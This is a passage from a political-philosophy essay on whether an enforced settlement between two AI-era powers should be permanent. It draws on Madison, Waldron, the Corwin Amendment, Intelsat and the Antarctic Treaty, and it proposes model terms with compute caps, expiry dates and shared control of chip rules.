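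Madison's solution was *tacit assent*, the idea that people who don't object to an established law can count as having agreed to it. Without it, he argued, majority rule would collapse too, since nobody who turns 21 has expressly agreed that a majority may bind them. Every new adult would need to consent to majority rule, or the whole society would have to readopt its laws unanimously.

Thomas Paine reached a similar view from the opposite political direction. In *Rights of Man* (1791) he attacked Edmund Burke for defending the English Parliament's promise, in the settlement of 1688, to submit itself and its posterity to the monarchy for ever. Paine called governing from beyond the grave the most ridiculous and insolent of tyrannies. But he accepted that old laws could remain valid, because "the non-repealing passes for consent".

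Both arguments work only if repeal is possible. Under a joint enforcer with no revision rule, people's failure to change the settlement would not show that they accepted it, just as staying in a locked room does not show that someone wants to be there. So Madison's defence of old laws does not cover such a settlement, and his principle about debts is the best argument left. A and B's successors might owe something to the people who spared them a dangerous race, but it's harder to see why they would owe it for ever.

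### Ulysses at the mast

Modern defenders of constitutional limits often compare them to a promise a person makes to themselves. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew block their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and orders them to ignore his pleas to be set free. Rothwell (2017) notes that the crew may untie him once the danger has passed, a detail that matters for permanent settlements.

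The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster made Ulysses the standard example of *precommitment*, in which people restrict their own later choices because they expect to choose badly. His book *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) quotes a similar comparison by the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza, who approved of laws so firm that not even the king can repeal them. Spinoza's example was the Persian kings in chapter 6 of the Book of Daniel.

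Daniel 6 is a strange example to choose, because the officials who proposed its irrevocable decree designed it as a trap. They persuade King Darius to forbid anyone to pray to any god or man but him for thirty days, then catch Daniel praying. Darius spends the day trying to save him, but the decree binds even the king, and he has to send Daniel to the lions.

Political theorist Stephen Holmes gave a stronger defence in "Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy" (1988). He argued that many constitutional rules create powers that would not exist without them, much as the rules of grammar let people say things. Voters cannot choose a government without rules about who may vote and how to count the votes. A nation that had to settle those rules again before every decision would be less able to govern itself.

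Holmes also argued, in answer to Jefferson, that a founding generation can stop the next generation from enslaving the one after it. The founders leave their children with fewer choices so that their grandchildren will have more. *AGI and Lock-in* similarly suggests that if permanent rule is technically possible, some permanent protection may be necessary to stop anyone from making bad values permanent.

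Entrenchment also protects minorities, who gain little from a right that the majority can repeal whenever it wants. The Coloured voters of the Cape would have kept their place on the common roll if the two-thirds rule had held. The right to vote is unusual because people who lose it are less able to win it back. A permanent guarantee of equal voting rights therefore leaves later generations more able to govern themselves.

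### Binding oneself and binding other people

Elster came to doubt the comparison he had made famous, between a constitution and Ulysses tied to the mast. In *Ulysses Unbound* he took up the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others. Ulysses had himself tied up for his own benefit, but a constitution's drafters are usually one faction among several, and they most want to restrain their opponents and whoever holds office after them. The delegates who protected the slave trade until 1808, for example, did so to restrain others rather than to guard against their own weakness.

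In *Ulysses Rebound*, Rothwell (2025) questions this debate's assumption that a real commitment must be self-imposed. Rothwell's doubt seems right for some duties, such as those that children have to their parents without having agreed to them. But even if a later generation can inherit a genuine commitment, it does not follow that it should be impossible to change.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron attacked the comparison more directly in his 1998 chapter *Precommitment and Disagreement*. Ulysses knows in advance that he will be out of his mind, and once he is safe he will agree that the ropes were a good idea. Citizens who want to change a constitutional right are usually thinking clearly. They have considered the matter and disagree with the founders, and often with one another.

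Waldron gave the example of Bridget, who is torn between religious views. One day she commits herself to faith in a personal God, locks up her library of theology and gives a friend the keys, asking him never to return them. A few months later her doubts return and she asks for the keys. If the friend refuses, he is taking sides between two of her considered views, rather than protecting her judgement from a passing madness.

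According to González-Ricoy's *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights* (2013), Waldron also argued that a democratic vote to adopt a constraint does not make the constraint democratic. A people could vote for an undemocratic policy, and it would still be undemocratic.

The philosopher David Estlund objected that Waldron's argument requires every view about rights to be open to *reasonable* objection, not just to disagreement, and some objections are crazy or vicious. If people did reasonably disagree about everything, they would also disagree about majority rule, which Waldron wanted to keep. Estlund's objection is persuasive, but it can justify entrenching only rules that no reasonable person rejects, and an equal division of future resources between A and B is not such a rule.

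Waldron distinguished the ropes that hold Ulysses, which decide nothing, from a court, which has to form its own view of what a rule requires. A chip that stops at a fixed number of operations resembles the ropes, while an AI system that interprets a treaty resembles the court. People who submit to the AI system must accept both their founders' decision and the system's rulings on disputes the founders never considered.

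### An amendment to protect slavery for ever

By February 1861 seven slave states had declared that they were leaving the United States. Members of Congress who hoped to keep the others in the Union proposed the Corwin Amendment, named after Representative Thomas Corwin of Ohio. It would have forbidden any later constitutional amendment giving Congress the power to abolish or interfere with a state's "domestic institutions", including slavery.

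In 1861 the House passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have protected slavery in the states from federal interference, by 133 votes to 65, one more than the required two-thirds. The Senate passed it by 24 to 12, exactly two-thirds. In his inaugural address Abraham Lincoln said that he had no objection to making this protection "express and irrevocable". The Civil War began in April, and only a handful of states ever ratified the amendment. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in December 1865.

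The Corwin Amendment, proposed in 1861, would have barred any constitutional amendment that gave Congress the power to interfere with slavery in the states. Suppose that enough states had ratified it, and that a machine rejected every amendment that violated it. The result would depend on how the machine was told to interpret it. The first section of the Thirteenth Amendment bans slavery directly, and the second lets Congress pass laws to enforce the ban. A machine that applied only the text might accept the first section, which gives Congress no power, and reject the second. It might also let the states repeal the Corwin Amendment first, because the amendment did not expressly protect itself.

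A machine that applied the amendment's purpose would block all of this, because the drafters wanted to assure the slave states that the rest of the country would never end slavery against their will. In the imagined South African case, the machine that followed the founders' purpose protected the voters better than the one that followed the text. Here, a machine that followed the founders' purpose would do much more harm than one that followed the text, because that purpose was to protect slavery.

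Nearly four million people were enslaved in 1860. Under the purposive machine, each would have remained enslaved until their state abolished slavery, and some states would have taken a long time. Kentucky and Delaware stayed in the Union, yet both refused to ratify the Thirteenth Amendment in early 1865, and slavery remained legal in both until the amendment took effect.

Perfect enforcement of the wider system would also have closed smaller ways out. Before the war, federal law required northern states to return people who had escaped from slavery. In 1851 a crowd in Boston rescued one of them, Shadrach Minkins, from a courtroom, and he reached Canada. The government prosecuted several of the rescuers, but juries convicted none. A machine that automatically located and returned everyone who fled would have sent Minkins back to slavery without needing jurors.

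The best defence of the amendment is that it might have prevented a war that killed at least 620,000 soldiers, though it probably could not have, since the seven states that had already left showed no sign of returning. If it had, enslaved people would have suffered for the peace without having had a vote on its terms. By Madison's test, their children would have inherited a burden far greater than any benefit.

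### A weapon that nobody may ever build

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that many groups would agree to prevent some catastrophes from happening even once, for example by permanently banning weapons powerful enough to make civilisation collapse. Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist political philosophy*, describe a scenario from Nick Bostrom that shows why such a ban might need strong enforcement. Weapons of mass destruction have so far been expensive and hard to make, but future technology might let anyone with an undergraduate degree in chemistry build a pathogen that could wipe out humanity.

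Unlike the Corwin Amendment, a ban on such a weapon benefits almost everybody, including people who would rather be free to build the weapon, since they too would die if somebody used one. A later generation that wrongly keeps the ban can still reconsider, but if it wrongly lifts the ban, there may be no generation after it to correct the mistake.

But enforcing the ban might also harm people, for example by blocking medical research that uses the same methods. Bostrom suggests that preventing cheap mass destruction might require cameras to track people's movements, and a government with that equipment could also watch its opponents. Barrett and Schmidt therefore warn that protection against one catastrophe might increase the risk of permanent totalitarian rule. They think uncertainty about values is a reason to favour free societies, which are less likely to entrench mistaken values.

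The ban should also be as narrow as possible. A rule against releasing pathogens that could end civilisation would probably never need lifting, but a list of banned laboratory techniques written for the same purpose might be out of date in ten years.

### Is perfect enforcement a good thing?

Even a just law might be worse if nobody could break it. *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (Rich 2013) uses the term *impossibility structures* for government measures that make a crime practically impossible for everyone. Ordinary criminal law forbids an act but leaves people able to commit it. A camera at a traffic light catches drivers who run the light, whereas a device that applied the brakes automatically would be an impossibility structure. Chips that cannot exceed A and B's cap would be another.

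Rich identifies several benefits. Such a device prevents the harm itself and saves the cost of investigating and imprisoning offenders. It treats everyone alike, whereas police officers and prosecutors choose whom to pursue and may do so based on race or personal dislike. It also spares innocent people searches and questioning.

His objections are just as specific:

- **Broad laws.** A speed limit also stops people who could drive faster safely. Citizens may accept a broad law because they expect loose enforcement, and a device that caught every case would take away what made it tolerable.
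- **Vague laws.** Many crimes depend on a person's intentions, which machines can't measure reliably, so a device has to block some innocent acts or allow some guilty ones.
- **Moral education.** Punishment teaches that an act is wrong. People who cannot commit an act may never learn why they shouldn't.
- **Useful lawbreaking.** A driver may speed to get an injured person to hospital, and a captain may enter a forbidden port in a storm. Police and courts can excuse them afterwards. A device can excuse only the emergencies that its designers foresaw, and people will abuse any exception it contains.

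Minkins's rescue belongs with the last objection. If A exceeded the cap on computing power for a month during a pandemic to design a vaccine, that might belong there too.

In a 2012 newspaper column, quoted in Elon University's *Michael Rich publishes op-ed in The New York Times*, Rich accepted such devices for offences that require no guilty state of mind but thought them too great a threat to freedom for most crimes. He worried mainly about losing the freedom to have criminal thoughts, a concern that applies more to drugs that suppress desires than to limits on chips. In *When preventing crime stunts moral growth*, Rich tests the idea on drunk driving, which Americans condemn but do more than 100 million times a year. A car that won't start when it detects alcohol would force them to decide how seriously they meant the law.

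Another legal scholar, W. Robert Thomas (2024), argues that a state has a general duty not to enforce its own laws to the maximum, though strong enough reasons can override that duty. Thomas gives several reasons, including that too much enforcement is oppressive, defeats its own purpose and can impede progress.

Defenders of strict enforcement reply that these objections mistake faults in the law for faults in the machine that enforces it. If a speed limit is too low, the legislature should raise it, and if slavery is wrong, the law should abolish it. Danny Rosenthal's *Assessing Digital Preemption (and the Future of Law Enforcement?)* (2011) considers devices that governments program to prevent lawbreaking. According to Rich, Rosenthal regards them as a more effective version of controls governments already use, such as locks on steering columns.

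Loose enforcement also harms people, because discretion often favours those with money and connections. Ulysses S. Grant argued in his 1869 inaugural address that strict enforcement is the most effective way to get a bad law repealed. People are more likely to organise against a law that affects them every day than one the police seldom apply.

This is a good reply as long as the law can change. Perfect enforcement of a speed limit would annoy drivers for a year or two, and then they would vote to raise it. Grant's argument doesn't help people living under a settlement with no revision rule, because no legislature can act on their anger. Rich's objections are therefore much stronger against a permanent settlement than against ordinary law, where they are mostly reasons for careful drafting and emergency exceptions.

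### When does permanence pay?

A simple calculation can show what the choice depends on. Let *g* be the yearly gain from certainty, which exists because people make better plans when they know that a rule will last. Let *p* be the probability that the rule is mistaken, and *c* the yearly cost of a mistaken rule until somebody revises it. If the rule can change, people take *r* years to notice the mistake and correct it. If the rule is permanent, the cost continues for the whole period of *H* years. Permanence is the better choice when

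*gH* > *pc*(*H* − *r*)

Suppose that certainty is worth 1 unit a year, that a mistake costs 20 units a year and that a correction takes 20 years. The table shows how much better or worse a permanent rule does than a revisable one:

| Chance that the rule is mistaken | Over 20 years | Over 40 years | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | +20 | +24 | +36 | +216 |
| 10% | +20 | 0 | −60 | −960 |
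| 30% | +20 | −80 | −380 | −4,880 |

If the chance of a mistake is below *g*/*c*, here 5%, the permanent rule is better over any period. Above that level, it is better only for a limited time. With a 10% chance of a mistake, it is better for up to 40 years and worse afterwards. This fits A and B's situation reasonably well. A term that cannot be revised may be very valuable while both powers are racing, but the case for it weakens with time.

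The chance that a rule is mistaken is also likely to grow over time. A rule that is right today can become wrong when technology or circumstances change. If the chance of this is 1% each year, it is about 63% over a century. Founders who are 96% sure of their rule today should be much less sure that it will still be right in 200 years.

Discounting the future can reverse the result. If each year counts for 5% less than the one before, the rule with a 10% chance of being mistaken is better made permanent, whatever period is considered, because most of the damage comes too late to count for much. But Barrett and Schmidt report that most philosophers reject discounting people's well-being just because they live later. Discounting would also let the founders count their own benefits in full and only a fraction of their descendants' losses, which is what Jefferson objected to.

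The answer is different for the weapon ban. Suppose that civilisation is worth 100 units a year, and that a revisable ban has a 0.1% chance each year of being lifted with fatal results. Civilisation would then last about 632 of the next 1,000 years on average, for an expected loss of roughly 37,000 units. If a mistaken ban loses 20 units a year, a permanent ban with a 10% chance of being mistaken would lose about 2,000 units more than one that people could correct. Even if the ban were certainly mistaken, it would lose only about 20,000 more. The permanent ban is much better because the loss it prevents is so large and cannot be reversed.

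But this calculation assumes that the permanent enforcer is safe. If an enforcer powerful enough to search every laboratory also had a 0.1% chance each year of destroying civilisation or ruling it tyrannically, it would be expected to cause as much harm as it prevented. Nobody can estimate these probabilities well, and small changes in them can reverse the result, so the calculation is more useful for identifying questions than for choosing a policy.

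It also adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. If the Corwin Amendment had prevented the Civil War, its supporters could have counted a large gain from certainty, but no total would have made it fair to impose the losses on four million enslaved people.

### Can people complain about a settlement that made them?

Suppose that in 2200 a woman in country B wants to end the deal with A, and the joint enforcer blocks every attempt. She says that her ancestors had no right to decide this for her. A defender of the settlement might answer that she has no complaint:

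1. Without the settlement, the last two centuries would have gone differently, and her ancestors would have met other people or had children at other times.
2. She would therefore never have been born.
3. Her life is worth living.
4. So the settlement has not made her worse off than she would have been without it.

Philosophers call this the *non-identity problem*. It is a serious puzzle, but the argument would excuse too much. A person born into slavery in 1900 under a perfectly enforced Corwin Amendment would also owe their existence to it, and nobody would conclude that slavery did them no wrong. Barrett and Schmidt describe the usual replies. Many philosophers think people can wrong their descendants by bringing them into a world where their rights will be violated or they will not have enough, even if those descendants would otherwise not exist. Others think people owe duties to future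 generations, whoever their members turn out to be.

The argument also applies only to the original decision. When the enforcer rejects the woman's amendment in 2200, it acts against someone who is already alive and whose life would go differently if the amendment were accepted. She can object to that refusal regardless of how she came to exist.

It is less clear whom she should complain to. Barrett and Schmidt report Ludvig Beckman's argument that present governments do not rule over future people, because future people can repeal or change any law they inherit. On his view, the woman would share responsibility for an ordinary old law, since her own generation chose to keep it. This argument no longer holds if a machine prevents repeal. The founders would then be ruling her after their deaths, and they would need to justify that rule to people who could neither vote for them nor remove them.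 Some political theorists already say that earlier generations dominate later ones, because the earlier generations have unchecked power over later people's lives. That description fits much better when living people cannot repeal the laws they inherit.

The case is harder if she doesn't want to complain. Two centuries of schooling and public ceremony may have taught everyone in B to see the deal as the foundation of peace. Their approval might be sincere, and Jefferson, Madison and Paine would all have taken it seriously. But the settlement would have helped produce the approval that was supposed to justify it. The philosopher Bernard Williams proposed a test for such cases, under which people's acceptance of a power does not justify it if that power produced the acceptance.

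Applied strictly, the test would condemn almost every society, because all societies teach children to value their institutions. Democracies teach children to value voting, but few people think this makes citizens' support for democracy worthless. Those citizens can read the arguments against democracy and meet people who reject it, and some do change their minds. An enforcer that kept itself stable by banning philosophy, one of the methods discussed in *AGI and Lock-in*, would deny B's citizens that chance. Even if everyone in B then approved of the settlement, their approval would be no evidence that it was good.

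## Can a settlement be binding and still open to revision?

The woman in B who wants to end the deal in 2200 would have much less to complain about if the enforcer accepted a lawful way to change it. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that it may be good to build institutions that resist all but a few chosen sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Such an enforcer would stop A from cheating and a general from seizing power, but would carry out an amendment that voters in both countries had properly passed.

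A and B can leave their settlement open to revision by mutual agreement because their commitment problem is solved once neither can change it alone. Preventing joint changes as well adds nothing, unless one side can coerce the other into agreeing.

### A prize worth capturing

If an enforcer blocks every other way out of a settlement, anyone who wants different terms has to control the revision rule. Suppose a joint council of 100 members, half from each country, can amend the deal by a two-thirds vote. A's 50 delegates need 17 of B's. Under an ordinary treaty, B's government could disown delegates who had sold their votes and refuse to comply. A joint enforcer would carry out the amendment and defend the new terms against B as firmly as it had defended the old ones. In Forethought's model, A could gain another 5,000 units by winning over just those 17 delegates.

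Moral reflection has the same weakness. If AI systems do the reflecting, whoever trains them can influence their conclusions. *AGI and Lock-in* mentions that a group unsure of its own values might lock in only the conditions under which later people deliberate, but someone would still have to decide which conditions were fair.

The membership of the voting body needs as much protection as the voting threshold, as South Africa's enlarged Senate showed. Designers can also limit how much anyone who captures the rule could change, and how quickly.

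### Expiry dates

William MacAskill proposes in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) that every major new law or institution should expire after a set period, such as 20 years, unless people reauthorise it. He thinks this makes most sense for issues that nobody yet knows enough about to decide well, such as the rights of AI systems or the use of resources in space.

He adds that the period could depend on how much computation has taken place, since AI might squeeze decades of change into a few years. Suppose a law expires once the world has done as much computation as it would do in 20 years at today's rate. If the rate doubled every year, the law would expire during the fifth year. But a party that wanted the law to end could run its computers harder, so this method works best alongside a cap on computing power.

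MacAskill's main precedent is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set it up in 1964 under interim agreements. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), everyone expected the American lead in satellite technology to shrink. The other members accepted terms that favoured the United States in return for a promise of new talks.

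The United States began with 60.1% of the votes. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5 percentage points beyond the US share. For some of them, the requirement fell to 8.5 points if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held 8.5, so the Europeans alone could delay these decisions but not block them indefinitely.

However, the interim agreements had no fixed expiry date. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) aimed for permanent arrangements by 1 January 1970, but Article XV kept the interim terms in force until the new ones replaced them. The permanent terms, which capped the American share at 40%, took effect in February 1973. The United States kept its majority for the three extra years, although any member could have left on three months' notice.

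Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) uses this model in a draft treaty for a group of democracies to develop AGI together. The members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first, but the draft does not say what happens if they miss the date. Unlike the American lead in satellites, an American lead in AI might grow, which would make the United States less willing to accept less influence later in exchange for early control.

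The draft's revision rule might let the United States amend the treaty alone. Amendments need two-thirds of the votes. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, the other founders 15%, and countries that obey the rules 10%, while the project would sell the remaining 23% in stages. If unsold shares don't count, the United States would start with 52 of 77, or 67.5%. In Forethought's summary of the plan, amendments also need the consent of two-thirds of the founders, which would prevent this, but the draft text leaves that requirement out.

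### Scheduled reviews

A review clause forces the parties to talk, or lets one of them insist on talks, without threatening to end the deal. The best-known example is in the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which reserves the continent for peaceful purposes. Its text (reprinted in the Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1975) lets any voting member call a review conference once the treaty has been in force for 30 years. Forethought suggests that this clause may have made the treaty possible, because the signatories did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would turn out to be.

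*Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* explains that the negotiators also left out mining because they thought it premature to cover. They took up the question in 1970, after companies asked about prospecting in the ocean around Antarctica.

Near the end of the 30 years, the foreword to a study by Frank Klotz warned that the treaty could face major revision, or even elimination, in 1991. No member called a conference. Instead, the members agreed that year to ban mining, in a protocol that any voting member can ask to have reviewed from 2048.

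The Antarctic Treaty survived its review date partly because it continued unless the members agreed to change it. It also helped that no country was about to dominate Antarctica, so the treaty's survival is weak evidence that a similar agreement would last between rivals in a race.

A fixed term can also turn into a permanent one. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, required its members to decide after 25 years whether to extend it for a limited time or indefinitely. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, so states without nuclear weapons could no longer make later extensions depend on disarmament by the nuclear-armed states.

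### Committing only part of the future

Forethought suggests that people who make private deals about their future wealth should be able to stake only a limited share of it, perhaps 10%. The same cap would suit A and B surprisingly well. Suppose that each promises to put a fixed share of whatever it ends up with into a common pool, which they divide equally. At even odds of winning the race, the deal is worth the following to each side:

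| Share committed | Winner keeps | Loser keeps | Guaranteed amount worth as much to each side today |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 1 | 100 |
| 1% | 9,950 | 51 | 712 |
| 10% | 9,500 | 501 | 2,182 |
| 50% | 7,500 | 2,501 | 4,331 |
| All | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

With logarithmic utility, committing 10% provides almost 80% of the benefit of committing everything, because saving the loser from near-total ruin matters far more than dividing the rest equally. The smaller deal is also easier to enforce. A winner with 9,500 units would risk them all for the last 500 only if its chance of success were above 99.4%, compared with about 92.5% under an equal split.

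Even with the cap, A and B would race for the other 90%, with all the dangers of a race, so they would need the limit on computing power as well.

### A later AI that can cancel the deal

Courts already release people from contracts they signed under duress or through certain kinds of mistake, but poor judgement alone is not enough. Forethought suggests that the parties to an early deal could agree on a more generous rule. A future AI model, chosen in advance, would void the deal if it concluded that a party had badly misjudged the terms, given what was knowable when they signed.

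The model would have to distinguish a mistake from regret. If A discovers that it would have won the race, it regrets a risk that it understood when it settled. If the negotiators relied on AI advisers that shared a hidden flaw, they made a mistake.

Cancelling the whole deal would be a poor remedy for a mistake in one term. If A had a 90% chance of winning by then, a return to the race would be worth about 3 units to B and almost 4,000 to A. A would have a strong incentive to build or choose a model that found mistakes, and B would have to deny even real ones. Letting the model suspend only the faulty term and substitute a fallback the parties had written when they signed would be safer.

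### Delays and shared keys

A delay between passing an amendment and carrying it out gives people time to expose a bribe or hold an election. The delay should last long enough for the weaker side to prepare, but engineers cannot wait two years to fix a security flaw. Emergency repairs could take effect at once and lapse after 90 days unless the normal procedure confirmed them.

Splitting the power to update the enforcer is harder. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers AI chips that obey a shared set of rules. Several states or blocs, called approvers, would all have to sign any new rules. Each version of the rules would expire after, say, three months, so that nobody could keep running an old one. If the approvers could not all agree on a new version, a majority could extend the current one.

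This arrangement does not work with only two approvers. If an extension needs both signatures, either A or B can shut down every chip by refusing to sign. If it needs only one, A can publicly agree to stricter rules, then secretly extend the old version and keep using it in a hidden data centre. With three approvers and a two-thirds rule, neither A nor B could block or grant an extension alone. The third approver could be a bloc of smaller states, though two of the three could still collude against the other.

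The proposal includes two further protections. Chips whose rules expired could fall back on a baseline that always allowed small computations, much like a bill of rights, though this would be very difficult to build into early versions. Alternatively, the rules could work as a ratchet that can be loosened but never tightened. This would prevent abusive new restrictions, but it would also prevent states from adding a restriction when they discover a new danger.

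A worse danger is that A could bypass the rules on its own chips and then refuse to sign any change, leaving everyone else bound. Any two approvers should therefore be able to release all the chips at the same time. They could misuse this power, but neither A nor B would gain a head start.

### Why a known ending can unravel a deal

Expiry dates have a weakness that game theorists find by reasoning backwards from the end. Take the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before, where each side gets 3 when both cooperate and 1 when both defect, and a side that cheats a cooperating partner gets 5 and leaves the partner with 0. Suppose that the deal lasts exactly three rounds and nothing outside the game punishes a cheat:

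1. In round three, no future cooperation is at stake. Each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1.
2. In round two, both sides know that they will get 1 in the next round whatever they do now. If the other side cooperates, cooperating yields 3 + 1 = 4 and defecting yields 5 + 1 = 6. Both defect.
3. In round one, both sides know that the next two rounds will bring 1 each. Cooperating against a cooperator yields 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 and defecting yields 7. Both defect.

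Each side gets 3 in total, when three rounds of cooperation would have given it 9. The same argument applies to 300 rounds. It assumes that both sides know the end date and trust each other to reason perfectly. People in laboratory versions of the game often cooperate until shortly before the end, but two governments with very capable AI advisers might behave more as the theory predicts.

A machine that enforced the terms until they expired would prevent defection before then, but each side could still prepare for the new talks. Forethought warns that both might race for the strongest position at those talks and that the original deal might then collapse.

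Overlapping renewal removes the payoff of 5. Both sides extend the locks on their chips well before the locks expire, so a side that refuses to renew is still locked when the other learns of the refusal, and both become free at the same time. The side that refused then gets 1 instead of 3 in each later round, and renewing is the better choice even in the last round. Overlapping renewal stops helping once one side expects to win an open race, because the race is then worth more to that side than the deal.

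By contrast, cooperation can survive when the end date is uncertain, because no round is known to be the last. If there is a two-thirds chance after each round that the deal continues, it lasts three rounds on average. Each side then expects 9 from steady cooperation. A side that cheats gets 5 immediately and expects 2 more from later rounds, for a total of 7.

A and B could make the draw random by each sealing a secret number and then combining the two. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has no known last round either, since it would last until developers could build superintelligence safely. But somebody has to judge when that condition has been met, and a party that foresaw the judgment could prepare for it. Uncertainty about the last round also makes it harder for everyone else to plan.

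### Who gains when the talks reopen?

Suppose that A and B split everything equally for 20 years and the deal then expires. If A's chance of winning a race has risen to 90% by then, A would accept no less than 3,981 units and B no less than 3. If they divide the surplus above those minimums equally, A gets about 6,990 and B about 3,010. If A's chance has risen to 99%, B gets only about 440.

Both sides lose from this when they sign, since neither knows which of them will be ahead later. If each is equally likely to be the 90% favourite in 20 years, the expiring deal is worth about the same to each side as a guaranteed 4,590 units, compared with 5,000 for a permanent deal. If the favourite's chance will be 99%, the expiring deal is worth about 2,050.

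The outcome depends on what happens if the talks fail. If the old terms continue, B can refuse a worse offer and keep its 5,000 units, but if the deal lapses, B is bargaining under the threat of a race. Letting the old terms continue protects a weaker party that likes the original bargain, but it also protects a privileged one, as it did the United States in Intelsat.

A and B should therefore let some terms expire and not others. Shares of resources should continue by default, because reopening them mostly rewards whoever has grown stronger. Rules about what anyone may do with the resources should expire, because the people who write them know little about what their successors will need.

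### Who speaks for people not yet born?

Some countries have appointed officials to represent future generations. A 2015 law in Wales created a commissioner who reviews how public bodies consider the long-term effects of their decisions. They must take reasonable steps to follow the commissioner's recommendations unless they have good reason not to, but the commissioner cannot block a decision. Sophie Howe, who first held the post, opposed a new motorway near Newport, and in 2019 the First Minister cancelled it against a planning inspector's advice. He cited the road's cost and environmental damage, so it is hard to tell how much her opposition mattered.

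Hungary's parliament elected a commissioner for future generations in 2008, whose independent office could investigate environmental threats. In 2012 a new constitution, passed by the governing parties alone, reduced the post to a deputy under a single ombudsman. The same constitution refers to preserving natural resources for future generations. Israel's parliament created a similar post in 2001 and appointed nobody to it after the first term ended.

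Offices that represent future generations are easy to weaken because future people cannot vote. A veto would strengthen such an office, but it would protect existing arrangements, which may harm those people. Commissioners also have to guess what future people will want. They can reasonably assume that everyone will want clean water, but they cannot know how people in 2200 will want to divide distant stars. Giving these offices the power to delay an amendment and publish objections seems about right.

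Future people can also speak for themselves once they grow up. If voters' ages are spread evenly from 18 to 80, about a third will have reached adulthood since a vote held 20 years earlier. A settlement could require majorities of both these new voters and all voters to renew any expiring term. The new voters' approval would be better evidence of consent than the silence Madison relied on, provided they could hear the case against the terms.

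### Model terms for A and B

A and B could combine these devices as follows:

1. Each side puts 10% of its future resources into a common pool, which they divide equally. This term has no expiry date.
2. Each side limits its computing power. Chips stay locked for two years, and the sides renew the locks every January in small batches.
3. Rules on how either side may use its resources expire after 20 years, or sooner if the world's total computation passes an agreed amount. Renewal needs a majority of all voters in each country and a majority of those who have come of age since the last vote.
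4. Any other amendment needs both legislatures, a referendum in each country and a two-year wait. Emergency repairs take effect at once and lapse after 90 days.
5. The same procedure protects this list, the membership of every body that votes or signs under it, and the method of choosing that membership.
6. A, B and a bloc of other states control the enforcer's updates. New rules need all three signatures. Any two can extend the current rules or release every chip from the limit at the same moment.
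7. At each 20-year review, two AI models, one chosen by each side and tested by the other, look for terms that were mistaken when the parties signed. If both models agree, a fallback replaces the term until voters decide.
8. A commissioner in each country can delay an amendment for one year but cannot veto it.
9. The enforcer can block a breach immediately. Only a human panel, with members from A, B and the bloc, can impose a lasting penalty.
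10. The joint force always stays smaller than A's and B's own forces combined.

Suppose A pulls ahead and refuses to renew its locks. B has almost a year to respond, and it keeps its share of the pool even if A wins the race. If A captures the bloc of other states, the two can extend the existing rules for as long as they like, but they cannot impose new ones on B. If everyone comes to see the settlement as a mistake and the amendment procedure fails, A and B can still overrule the joint force together.

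The tenth term creates a risk that A and B will use their combined strength to abolish the commissioners and the referendums, then divide everything between their leaders. The enforcer could confirm that a vote took place, but it would be much harder to confirm that people had voted freely. Citizens would still depend on soldiers and officials who were willing to refuse an order, and the terms don't stop either government from replacing those people with machines.
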